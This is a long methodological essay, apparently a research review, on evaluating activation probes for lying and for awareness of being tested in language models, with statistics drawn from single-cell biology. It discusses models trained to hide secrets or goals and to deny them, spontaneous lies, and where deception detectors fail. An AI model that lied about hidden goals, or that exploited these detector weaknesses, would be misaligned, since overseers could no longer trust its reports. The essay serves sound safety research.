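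$$\tfrac{2}{3}(t + k) + \tfrac{1}{3}(t - k) = t + \tfrac{1}{3}k .$$

Giving the two kinds of data equal weight would cancel $k$. A logistic regression can reduce its reliance on $k$ without equal weights, because predicting from compliance increases its loss on the last third of the data.

Some of the improvement comes from the choice of token rather than the new questions. The truth probe for plain text reads activations at the last token of the statement. When von Klinski and colleagues moved it to the token that marks the end of the reply, its shared-persona score rose from 0.607 to 0.898. Expanding the chat-format version with the instructions to answer wrongly, but no new topics, raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The choice of token therefore mattered more than the new questions for the personas, but less for compliance.

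The perfect test scores are weak evidence of a general lie detector, because the researchers designed the training data to separate honesty from the confounders in the tests. The persona results are more informative, since the training data contained no personas. But in the persona tests, too, the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instructions, and the new questions prepare the probe for that situation.

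The averages also hide weaker results for some personas. For the British wizard, the probe's shared-persona score is 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Fictional personas were the hardest on all three models, possibly because training text describes their worlds in such detail that facts about those worlds become entangled with real ones. The study covers only single exchanges in which a system prompt sets the persona, so it does not test how models can drift out of their assistant character over a long conversation.

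### Jokes, rehearsals and translations

A deception detector can also fail by responding to harmless text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B on replies with no attempt to deceive.

| Harmless task | Replies that the probes flag as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of wrong answers, counterfactuals, reciting a line in a rehearsal | 87–100% for both probes |
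| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Under 36% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but they don't show exactly what the probes detect instead. An actor's recital and a translation can both repeat a character's lie, yet only the recital reliably triggers the probes. The difference may come from the framing or from the scoring, which averages over every token in the reply. In Gupta and colleagues' examples, the model adds honest remarks about its translation or paraphrase, which could dilute the signal.

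The personas may also differ in how accurate their answers are. In the sample replies, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant says that the human eye can see evil spirits.

The rates also depend on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found an error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released threshold code. After the correction, one probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, down from at least 96%. If Gupta and colleagues' tests used the uncorrected thresholds, their false-alarm rates are probably too high. Correcting the thresholds would not improve the probes' performance much, because stricter thresholds also cause probes to miss more lies.

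### Lies that nobody asked for

The lies that matter most for safety are those a model tells without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these with instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed set, the prompt instructed the model to be honest, invent something or leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another model then sorted the replies.

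At one middle layer, the two settings' mean-difference directions had a cosine of 0.519 for invention and 0.435 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance. If two equally long directions each consist of a shared part and a specific part, with all three parts at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.5 means that half of each direction's squared length is shared. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, so the shared part appears mainly while the model processes its reply.

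Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.999, than from instructed to spontaneous deception, where the best AUROC was 0.918. When a probe trained on instructed replies had to name the type of deception, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the noisier labels for spontaneous deception kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. A simpler explanation is that a probe can separate the instructed classes by detecting the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous set. A probe trained on spontaneous replies has to use something in the replies themselves, which instructed lies may also contain.

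Pooled scores can hide a detector's weakness on spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separates instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely separates spontaneous deception from them. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive replies from an 8-billion-parameter model were spontaneous, as were 122 of the 2,928 from a 70-billion-parameter model. A detector that was perfect on instructed deception and performed at chance on spontaneous deception would still have overall AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.98.

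Researchers can also train models to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a secret and deny it. One set of models assumed that the user was female and used feminine grammar in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they believed this. The "Did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and honest replies) of 0.65 on these models, and a probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type performed close to chance. On prompted lies, the detectors that did not read the written reasoning had scored 0.81 to 0.85.

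Broader training data appear to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of material, balanced lies with honest replies, and controlled for length. Their probes worked well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had performed poorly. They also tested probes on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the transcripts had the same structure.

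This test is much stricter than most because the wording can't reveal the answer. The two models were trained differently, which could itself shift a probe's score, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also distinguished a single model's true goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The best probe is a small neural network that reads many tokens and six layers, so its success doesn't show that one direction would be enough.

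### Is a role-played falsehood a lie?

*How to Catch an AI Liar* defines a lie as a false statement from a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues also count such statements as lies, because the user reads the same false claim whatever led the model to produce it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that role-play involves any intention to deceive. They compare the model to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. In one scenario from an honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent and hide a security breach from the President. It wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and adrenaline. When asked to stop role-playing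 after such prompts, the model almost always returned to its usual identity.

Counting only knowing falsehoods, regardless of intent, still leaves it unclear how to classify role-play. Smith and colleagues point out that one could call everything said in a knowing role-play false, even when the character tells the truth, or hold that fiction is neither true nor false.

The model may also come to believe its role. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the prompt changed what the model believes about itself, its false answer is an honest mistake. Cooney and colleagues have the same worry about role-play prompts, so they use their prompted lies mainly to compare detectors with one another.

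Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such changes in belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures and applied a truth probe to false claims that those figures would have accepted. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. For comparison, they trained a model on harmful data until it became broadly misaligned, and its scores for false claims that excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

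The models' behaviour was consistent with the probe results. When challenged, the role-playing models defended their false claims 14% of the time, while the misaligned model did so 56% of the time. The behavioural evidence matters because the probe evidence is partly circular. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on the same kind of true and false statements as the probes that struggled in the stress test, and they acknowledge that such probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

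The choice of definition changes how to read the stress test. Under a shared persona, the true answer always contradicts the character's belief, so a probe's AUROC for the character's beliefs is one minus its AUROC for the assistant's. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.171 when measured against the assistant's beliefs and 0.829 against the character's. Someone who thinks a flat-earther character is honest when it calls the Earth flat could regard 0.829 as a fairly good result. This defence doesn't apply to the compliance test, because no character there believes that 7 + 6 is 11.

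## How many independent observations does a contrast contain?

Natarajan and colleagues trained each of their deception probes on many factual statements but only one pair of instructions. Treating such examples as independent is an error called pseudoreplication.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates pseudoreplication with two rats from a population whose true average on some measurement is 50. A researcher measures each rat ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2 and rejects the true average with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Analyzing the two rats' averages instead gives an interval of −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.287, because two rats provide very little information about a population.

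The error is common even where regulators give clear guidance. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% replicated the correct unit, and 46% contained pseudoreplication. A framing is like the treated parent, because the researcher applies it once and then measures many items that share it.

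### The variance of an average

Suppose a class contains $k$ framings with $n$ items each, and the researcher projects every activation onto some direction. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between framings and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between items within a framing. The class average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{kn} .$$

With two framings, 500 items each and both variances equal to 1, the variance of the mean is 1/2 + 1/1000, and the standard error is about 0.71. A researcher who treats the 1,000 items as independent divides the total variance of 2 by 1,000 and gets a standard error of 0.045, which is 16 times too small. Increasing the number of items to 50,000 per framing leaves the true standard error at 0.71. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 20 framings reduces it to 0.23.

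Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*, write the same result as a correction factor. If $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between sources, the naive variance is too small by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.5 and the factor is 250.5, so the 1,000 items count as about four independent ones. A weak correlation also matters when each source supplies many measurements. With 1,000 cells per donor and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the factor is about 51.

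A researcher can ignore the variance between framings, $\sigma_b^2$, if the claim concerns only the framings in the dataset, such as how a model responds to two particular announcements. The standard error is then 0.03. But a name such as "evaluation awareness" implies a claim about tests in general. For that claim, the standard error has to include $\sigma_b^2$, because the two announcements are a sample of only two framings.

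### Cells and donors

Single-cell sequencing often measures thousands of cells from a handful of donors. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) tested 14 statistical methods for analyzing such data. They found 18 datasets in which a laboratory had exposed the same kind of purified cells to the same conditions and measured them both individually and in bulk. They used the bulk results as the standard. The six methods that agreed best with the bulk results all combined the counts from each donor's cells before running a test, an approach called pseudobulk.

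Combining cells also reduces the number of zeros in the data, which could have explained the advantage. To find the cause, Squair and colleagues regrouped the cells at random into artificial donors and combined them as before. The advantage disappeared. Each artificial donor mixed cells from several real ones, so the differences between donors averaged out, and in one dataset the variance fell for 98.2% of genes. In the framing example, the same kind of mixing reduces the variance of a 500-item average from about 1, when the items share a framing, to about 0.004, when they are drawn from many different framings. Anyone who uses the smaller figure in a test will mistake ordinary differences between framings for an effect of the class.

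Squair and colleagues then simulated donors with no difference between groups and randomly labelled them "control" or "treatment". A typical method that compared individual cells wrongly identified hundreds of genes as different, while pseudobulk eliminated these false discoveries. Adding donors reduced the number of false discoveries, but adding cells increased it. The same thing happened when they split real, untreated donors into random groups. The false discoveries were enriched for hundreds of recognised biological functions, which made them look meaningful. A list of features with sensible names is therefore weak evidence that a difference is real.

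They also tested the methods on injured mouse spinal cords. A separate laboratory technique confirmed five of the six genes that only the pseudobulk method selected, and three of the 13 that only the cell-by-cell test selected.

### Pseudobulk or mixed models?

A mixed model instead keeps every cell and estimates the variance both between and within donors. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) recommended this approach in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, after simulating genes that did not differ between groups. The table shows the false positive rates of several methods at a nominal rate of 5%, with five donors per group.

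| Method | 50 cells per donor | 500 cells per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part model, ignoring donors | 56% | 86% |
| Same model after correcting for donors as if they were batches | 64% | 80% |
| Same model with donor as a random effect (a mixed model) | 7% | 7% |
| Pseudobulk, averaging the cells | 2% | 2% |

The second row shows the problem with removing each donor's own effect and then treating the cells as independent. This apparently sensible fix discards the variation between donors that the test needs to judge the difference between groups.

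Zimmerman and colleagues considered pseudobulk too cautious. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) reran the simulation after correcting a flaw that had given each method different random data and adding genes that really differed. At equal false-alarm rates, pseudobulk with averaging found more of these genes than the mixed models did. In *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, Junttila, Smolander and Elo (2022) compared 18 methods and also found that pseudobulk generally performed best. Methods that ignored donors were more sensitive, but up to 40% of their findings were false.

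The choice between pseudobulk and a mixed model may matter less than this dispute suggests. *Pseudobulk with proper offsets has the same statistical properties* (Lee and Han, 2024) proves that pseudobulk with a suitable adjustment for total counts gives almost the same estimates and standard errors as a mixed model if all of a donor's cells belong to the same group. The two approaches can disagree sharply if a donor contributes cells to both groups.

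Pseudobulk is even simpler for activations. If each framing belongs to one class and all framings have the same number of items, averaging within framings first changes the standard error of the mean difference but not the difference itself. Suppose three test framings have average projections of 0, 2 and 4, and three framings for ordinary use have averages of −1, 1 and 3. Each framing has 500 items with a standard deviation of 1. The class means differ by 1. A t-test on the 3,000 items gives a t-statistic of about 14, while a t-test on the six framing averages gives 0.61, with a p-value of 0.57.

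Using the same questions in both classes doesn't remove this problem, because the framings remain a source of variance.

### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël, whose word-count classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, also measured how much framings vary in practice for evaluation awareness. The study paired each of six framings that announce a test with each of six that describe ordinary use, and wrapped the same task text in all of them. This gave 36 mean-difference directions for each of ten models with up to 7 billion parameters.

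Noël scored each direction on 400 separate prompts by finding the layer where its AUROC was furthest above or below 0.5 and recording that distance. Several research groups have compared such scores across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested. The table gives the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. Every row uses the same test framing, which describes a trial under human supervision.

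| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would report that awareness grows with size, while one who used only the last would report the opposite. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two published studies report opposite signs, and both results fall within the range of these correlations.

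Four points can produce a strong correlation by chance, so Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776 across the 36 pairs, or 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller samples. This shows that the slopes don't come from the choice of scoring prompts. Both halves used the same four models, though, so the slopes may not hold for others.

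The directions depended far more on the framings than on the items. Directions from the same framing pair but separate halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, and a single item was enough to reach 0.9925. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749.

Even this figure may be too high, because some of those pairs share a framing with each other. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part that all pairs share, 39.9% to the test framing and 31.5% to the framing for ordinary use. If the directions have equal length, the expected cosine is about 0.67 for two pairs with the same test framing, 0.59 for two with the same ordinary framing, and 0.27 for two that share neither. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these cosines average 0.375, which matches the reported figure. Two researchers who each wrote their own framings should expect a cosine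 closer to 0.27.

By the same arithmetic, the cosine with the shared part is about 0.52 for a direction from one pair and about 0.83 for the average over all 36 pairs. But the shared part may still contain habits of the person who wrote the framings. In all three framings in the table, the writer tells the model that nobody is grading or reviewing the exchange, which real users seldom mention. Using framings by several writers would reduce this problem.

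Truth directions also change with the surrounding text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, adding an instruction to judge correctness made the probes for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones in early and middle layers.

The choice of items can matter more when they vary in form. Noël applied the same check to another study's contrast set and found that a direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set. The near-perfect agreement between item halves in the main experiment depends on holding the task text fixed.

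### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël answers this with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on choices such as who grades an exam. The method splits the variance of the scores into parts for the model, the framing, the items and their interactions. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

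Some of the remaining variance is harmless for comparing models. If one framing raised every model's score by 0.05, the ranking would stay the same. Rankings change when a framing raises some models' scores more than others'. The reliability of a comparison with $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of items is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_r^2/(kn)} ,$$

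where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measure how differently the models respond to framings and to items, and $\sigma_r^2$ is what remains. A reliability of 1 would mean that new framings and items always gave the same differences between models.

With one framing pair, the reliability is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because $\sigma_{mf}^2$ stays in the denominator at full size. This limit implies that $\sigma_{mf}^2$ is about 47 times $\sigma_m^2$. Unlimited framings would raise the reliability to 0.541, and item variance would prevent any further increase.

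The number of framings needed depends on how much the models really differ. With the variance that Noël measured and the same set of items, no number of framings can reach the conventional reliability target of 0.80. About nine framing pairs would be enough if the real differences were as large as published scores imply. A stricter calculation, which treats the two sides of each pair separately, requires 56 test framings.

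The stricter calculation is needed because the 36 pairs are also not independent. They come from only 12 framings, each of which appears in six pairs. Treating them as 36 separate draws is pseudoreplication at the level of pairs, and it puts the reliability of the full design at 0.629, compared with 0.257 when the analysis accounts for the crossing.

Technical choices had a large effect too. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit a published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop blank tokens. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, a change in invisible line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

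### What does a direction without content score?

An AUROC of 0.5 is not a fair baseline for these scores, so Noël built control directions that contain no consistent information about testing. The starting point was a published set of 204 matched prompt pairs. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$, the control direction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i) ,$$

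where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The calculation is otherwise identical to the one for the real direction. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the controls reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

They score so well partly because the scoring prompts differ in format as well as context, so many directions separate the classes. At a single layer, a random direction separated the classes with an average AUROC of about 0.60, counting separation whichever class scored higher. Choosing the best layer raises this figure further.

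Noël asked whether the published scores exceeded the controls by at least two standard deviations. One of the four models passed with one prompt format, and two other models passed with the second. The published notebook contains both formats and doesn't record which one produced the results.

These results don't show that models lack a representation of being tested. Noël's claim is about what conclusions the score can support, particularly whether it can rank models. The 12 framings were also designed as a set, so the framings researchers actually write might vary less. The main reliability figures come from only four small models.

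Noël later repeated the analysis on two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The correlations were again positive for some pairs and negative for others, but the figures changed. In OLMo-2, the model accounted for 13.1% of the variance, the reliability with one framing pair was 0.263, and 83% of the pairs gave a positive correlation. The figure of 0.8% therefore does not hold for every family, although reliability was far below 0.80 in all of them.

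### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually compute a direction at every layer and report the layer that works best. This also makes results look better than they are, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. Suppose a direction has no relation to the classes and the test set has 100 independent examples in each. Its AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best AUROC from 30 independent layers would average about 0.58. With 1,000 examples per class, that average drops to about 0.53.

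Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 30 layers usually amount to fewer than 30 independent tries. Noël also estimated the effect of layer choice in a published comparison of 15 models. Luck accounted for 30% of the typical score, but removing it lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. This inflation was similar for small and large models, so it did not create the trend.

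The size of the bias varies widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed better than the output only because the researchers chose it on the test data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a bias of at most 0.010 for probes that detect a language model's false statements.

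The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with mean-difference probes. It divides the training pairs into five parts, keeping both members of a pair in the same part. It then tests a probe on each part after building it from the other four, and selects the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Pairs that share a framing should also stay together, or the chosen layer may be the one where the probe best detects familiar wording.

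### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label test measures how well the whole procedure performs when the labels mean nothing. To account for the choice of layer, it has to repeat that choice every time:

1. Reassign the class labels at random.
2. Compute the direction again at every layer.
3. Choose the best layer by the original rule and record its score.
4. Repeat this $B$ times and count the shuffles, $c$, that score at least as high as the real labels.

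The p-value is $(1 + c)/(B + 1)$. When Vicidomini ran this test on the truth axis, the best of 29 layers averaged an AUROC of 0.588 with shuffled labels, against 0.938 with the real ones.

Reporting the average over layers instead can make the baseline look too low. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives an average of 0.488 for shuffled labels, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for real ones. But at the best layer, the shuffled-label probes averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. The real-label probes still do better, but by a smaller margin.

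The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used 100, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.01, and no layer could remain significant after correction for the number of layers tested. With 30 layers and the simplest correction, a researcher would need at least 599 shuffles. Recording only the best layer in each shuffle avoids the correction because it leaves a single test.

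Every other quantity estimated from the data also has to vary in the test. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions in training. The method subtracted an estimated baseline, which the shuffles initially kept fixed, and one result had a p-value of 0.0075. When Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

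The shuffles must also keep the independent units intact. If a dataset has a few framings per class, shuffling the labels of individual items breaks up the framings, just as Squair and colleagues' random regrouping broke up the donors, and produces a baseline with too little variation. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels of whole framings. Six framings per class allow 924 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Two per class allow only six assignments, which raises the minimum to 0.17. With one framing per class there are two assignments, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, however many items there are.

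## Does a large difference mean an important feature?

A large difference does not by itself mean that a feature is important. Enough independent framings can show that the difference is real, but its size also depends on the scale of the measurement and the amount of data, as biologists learned from fold changes.

Suppose a gene averages 0 reads in healthy tissue and 0.5 in diseased tissue. The ratio is infinite, so analysts often add a small constant to both averages before dividing. The table shows the resulting base-2 log fold change.

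| Constant added | Gene averaging 0 and 0.5 | Gene averaging 1,000 and 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.67 | 1.00 |

The constant added to the counts decides which gene ranks first. González-Velasco, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying similar populations across independent single cell studies without data integration* that adding 1 doubles a count of 1 but increases a count of 1,000 by only 0.1%. They estimate the constants from the fold changes in the data instead of choosing them in advance.

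Ratios of small counts are also noisy. If random sampling of reads is the only source of variation, two samples with an expected count of 2 reads each for a gene will differ by a factor of two or more about 64% of the time (including cases where only one count is zero), while two samples with an expected count of 200 will almost never differ that much. Yang, Rosenstiel and Schulenburg (2016), in *ABSSeq*, split fruit fly samples from the same developmental stage into two groups, so no gene should have differed. With three common methods, the false positives among weakly expressed genes tended to have high fold changes.

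### How shrinkage works

Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, deal with this noise by moving poorly supported fold changes toward zero. Their software works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each gene varies between replicates. Experiments often have only two or three replicates per group, so the software moves each estimate toward the typical value for genes with similar expression.
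2. Estimate each gene's log fold change from its own counts.
3. Fit a normal distribution centred on zero to the estimates from all genes. This describes how large the changes in this experiment tend to be.
4. Estimate each log fold change again, combining the gene's counts with that distribution.

If the estimate $\hat\beta$ from step 2 has roughly normal errors with standard error $s$, and the distribution from step 3 has variance $\tau^2$, the result is approximately

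$$\tilde\beta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,\hat\beta .$$

With $\tau = 1$, a weakly expressed gene with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.6. A strongly expressed gene with an estimate of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.3 shrinks only to 1.38, so it now ranks higher. An added constant adjusts only for low counts, while this formula also adjusts for high variability and small samples. With more data, $s$ falls and the shrinkage disappears.

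To test the method, Love and colleagues split samples from two mouse strains into halves and ranked the genes in each half by fold change. Only 21 of the top 100 genes in one half were also in the top 100 of the other. With shrunken fold changes, 81 were. This shows that the ranking is more reproducible, but not that it is more accurate, since a method that always ranked the same genes first would be perfectly reproducible.

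Ranking by statistical significance has the opposite bias. *Empirical bayes analysis of sequencing-based transcriptional profiling without replicates* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2010) compared one sample from each of two genotypes and checked the results against an analysis of all four samples per genotype. The top 100 genes from a simple significance test included one of the full analysis's top 100, while the top 100 by shrunken fold change included 33. The significance test favoured highly expressed genes because it could detect tiny changes in their expression.

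Love and colleagues add that the networks controlling genes are so interconnected that any real difference between groups probably affects many genes at least slightly. A large enough study will therefore find a statistically significant change in every affected gene. Their software can instead test whether a change exceeds a chosen minimum. The same caution applies to activations, because with enough prompts nearly every coordinate will differ significantly between the classes.

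### Coordinates with very large values

Researchers who compare activations usually subtract averages instead of dividing them, so they don't need an added constant. But raw differences depend on the scale of each coordinate. The table describes two independent, normally distributed coordinates.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within each class | 500 | 0.5 |
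| Difference between the class averages | 40 | 1 |
| Entry in the mean difference, scaled to length 1 | 0.9997 | 0.025 |
| d′ (difference divided by standard deviation) | 0.08 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The mean difference points almost entirely along the first coordinate, so a probe along that difference has an AUROC of only 0.52. If the researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the mean difference becomes (0.08, 2) and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

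With 100 examples per class, the larger difference of 40 has a standard error of 71, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The standard error for the second coordinate is 0.07. The researcher would need 5,000 examples per class to reduce the first standard error to 10.

Coordinates with extreme values are common in current models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on 5,000 text samples and looked for coordinates whose magnitude was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's activation. Twenty of the models had at least one. The table shows the extremes in four models, of which only Qwen3.5 9B had no coordinate that met both criteria.

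| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude at the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31 |

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that these magnitudes grow with model size within the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They also vary with architecture. In Chen and colleagues' data, the peak in Qwen3 32B is 23 times the peak in Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has a similar total size but uses only part of its network for each token.

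A coordinate that is equally large in every input cancels when the researcher subtracts the averages, so only its variation can distort the difference. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the extreme values usually occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. Averaging over tokens can still make them differ between classes if prompt lengths differ. Suppose the first token always has a value of 10,000 in one coordinate. It contributes 200 to the average over a 50-token prompt and 100 to the average over a 100-token prompt. If one class has 50-token prompts and the other has 100-token prompts, the mean difference will contain an entry of 100 that reflects only length.

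Leaving out the first token would prevent this, but may not be enough in every model. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* finds large values at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. It is safer to check each coordinate's spread at the tokens included in the average.

Large coordinates may also interfere with steering. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) computed mean differences between grammatical forms, such as singular and plural, in a range of models. In the middle layers of some models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, a few directions account for nearly all the variation in activations. These layers also contain coordinates with magnitudes of about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Steering was less effective in such layers, though probes could still identify the grammatical form accurately.

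The two-coordinate example suggests one possible reason. If a researcher scales the mean difference (40, 1) to a length of 10 before adding it, the second coordinate moves by only 0.25, a quarter of the difference between the classes on that coordinate. However, Li and Subramani's evidence is only a correlation, and they judged steering by whether a probe's classification changed, not by the model's output.

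### Do later layers use the large coordinates?

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, examined four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, each of which had between five and ten extreme coordinates. A layer first multiplies the activation by matrices of weights, so small weights on a coordinate mean that the layer responds to it weakly. For each matrix and coordinate $k$, they computed a score equivalent to

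$$\frac{1}{1 + g_k/\bar g} ,$$

where $g_k$ is the sum of the squared weights on coordinate $k$ and $\bar g$ is the average of this sum over all coordinates. A score of 0.5 means an average response, and 1 means none.

The extreme coordinates had median scores of 0.70 to 0.78 in the matrices that select what information attention copies between tokens. Nearly all the extreme coordinates scored higher than nearly all the ordinary ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness. They also trained a model in which these matrices could not ignore any coordinate. In that model, the extreme values were smaller but persisted, and other parts of the network responded to them less.

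"Blindness" is a strong word for these scores. At 0.75, the weights on a coordinate are still about 58% of the usual size, and each score comes from the layer that responds least, so an extreme coordinate could still have a substantial effect. The key matrices, which help determine which tokens attention focuses on, had scores much closer to average, at 0.53 to 0.59. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, that extreme coordinates act as a bias on attention and that removing them can make a model worse. A coordinate can therefore be important to the model in general but unrelated to honesty or deception.

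### When to standardise

For detecting a concept, d′ is a better measure than the raw difference, but researchers should compute it on new examples. *Sweep Less, Steer More* computes it from the activations that produced the steering vector, which requires no further runs of the model. Reusing those activations can greatly exaggerate the separation. The mean difference between the two classes of pure noise in the first section had a length of about 9. The standard deviation along it was 1, so d′ was also about 9, although it would be close to 0 on new examples. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

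Standardising is less suitable for explaining what the model does, because later layers don't divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate in the example and a weight of 1 on the second. The difference between the classes then changes the neuron's average input by 4 through the first coordinate and by 1 through the second. The standardised differences, 0.08 and 2, rank the coordinates in the opposite order because they measure how well each coordinate distinguishes individual inputs.

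Many models also rescale the whole activation before each layer by dividing it by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. Take an activation with one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 others at magnitude 1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so the smaller coordinates shrink to 0.064. If the large coordinate were 500 instead, they would shrink only to 0.127. Halving one coordinate therefore roughly doubles the other 4,095 inputs to the next layer. Standardising each coordinate separately would hide this effect.

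The original units are clearly better for steering, because adding the raw difference moves one class average onto the other. Standardising also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. Adjusting for the full within-class covariance avoids this.

### Ratios for sparse features

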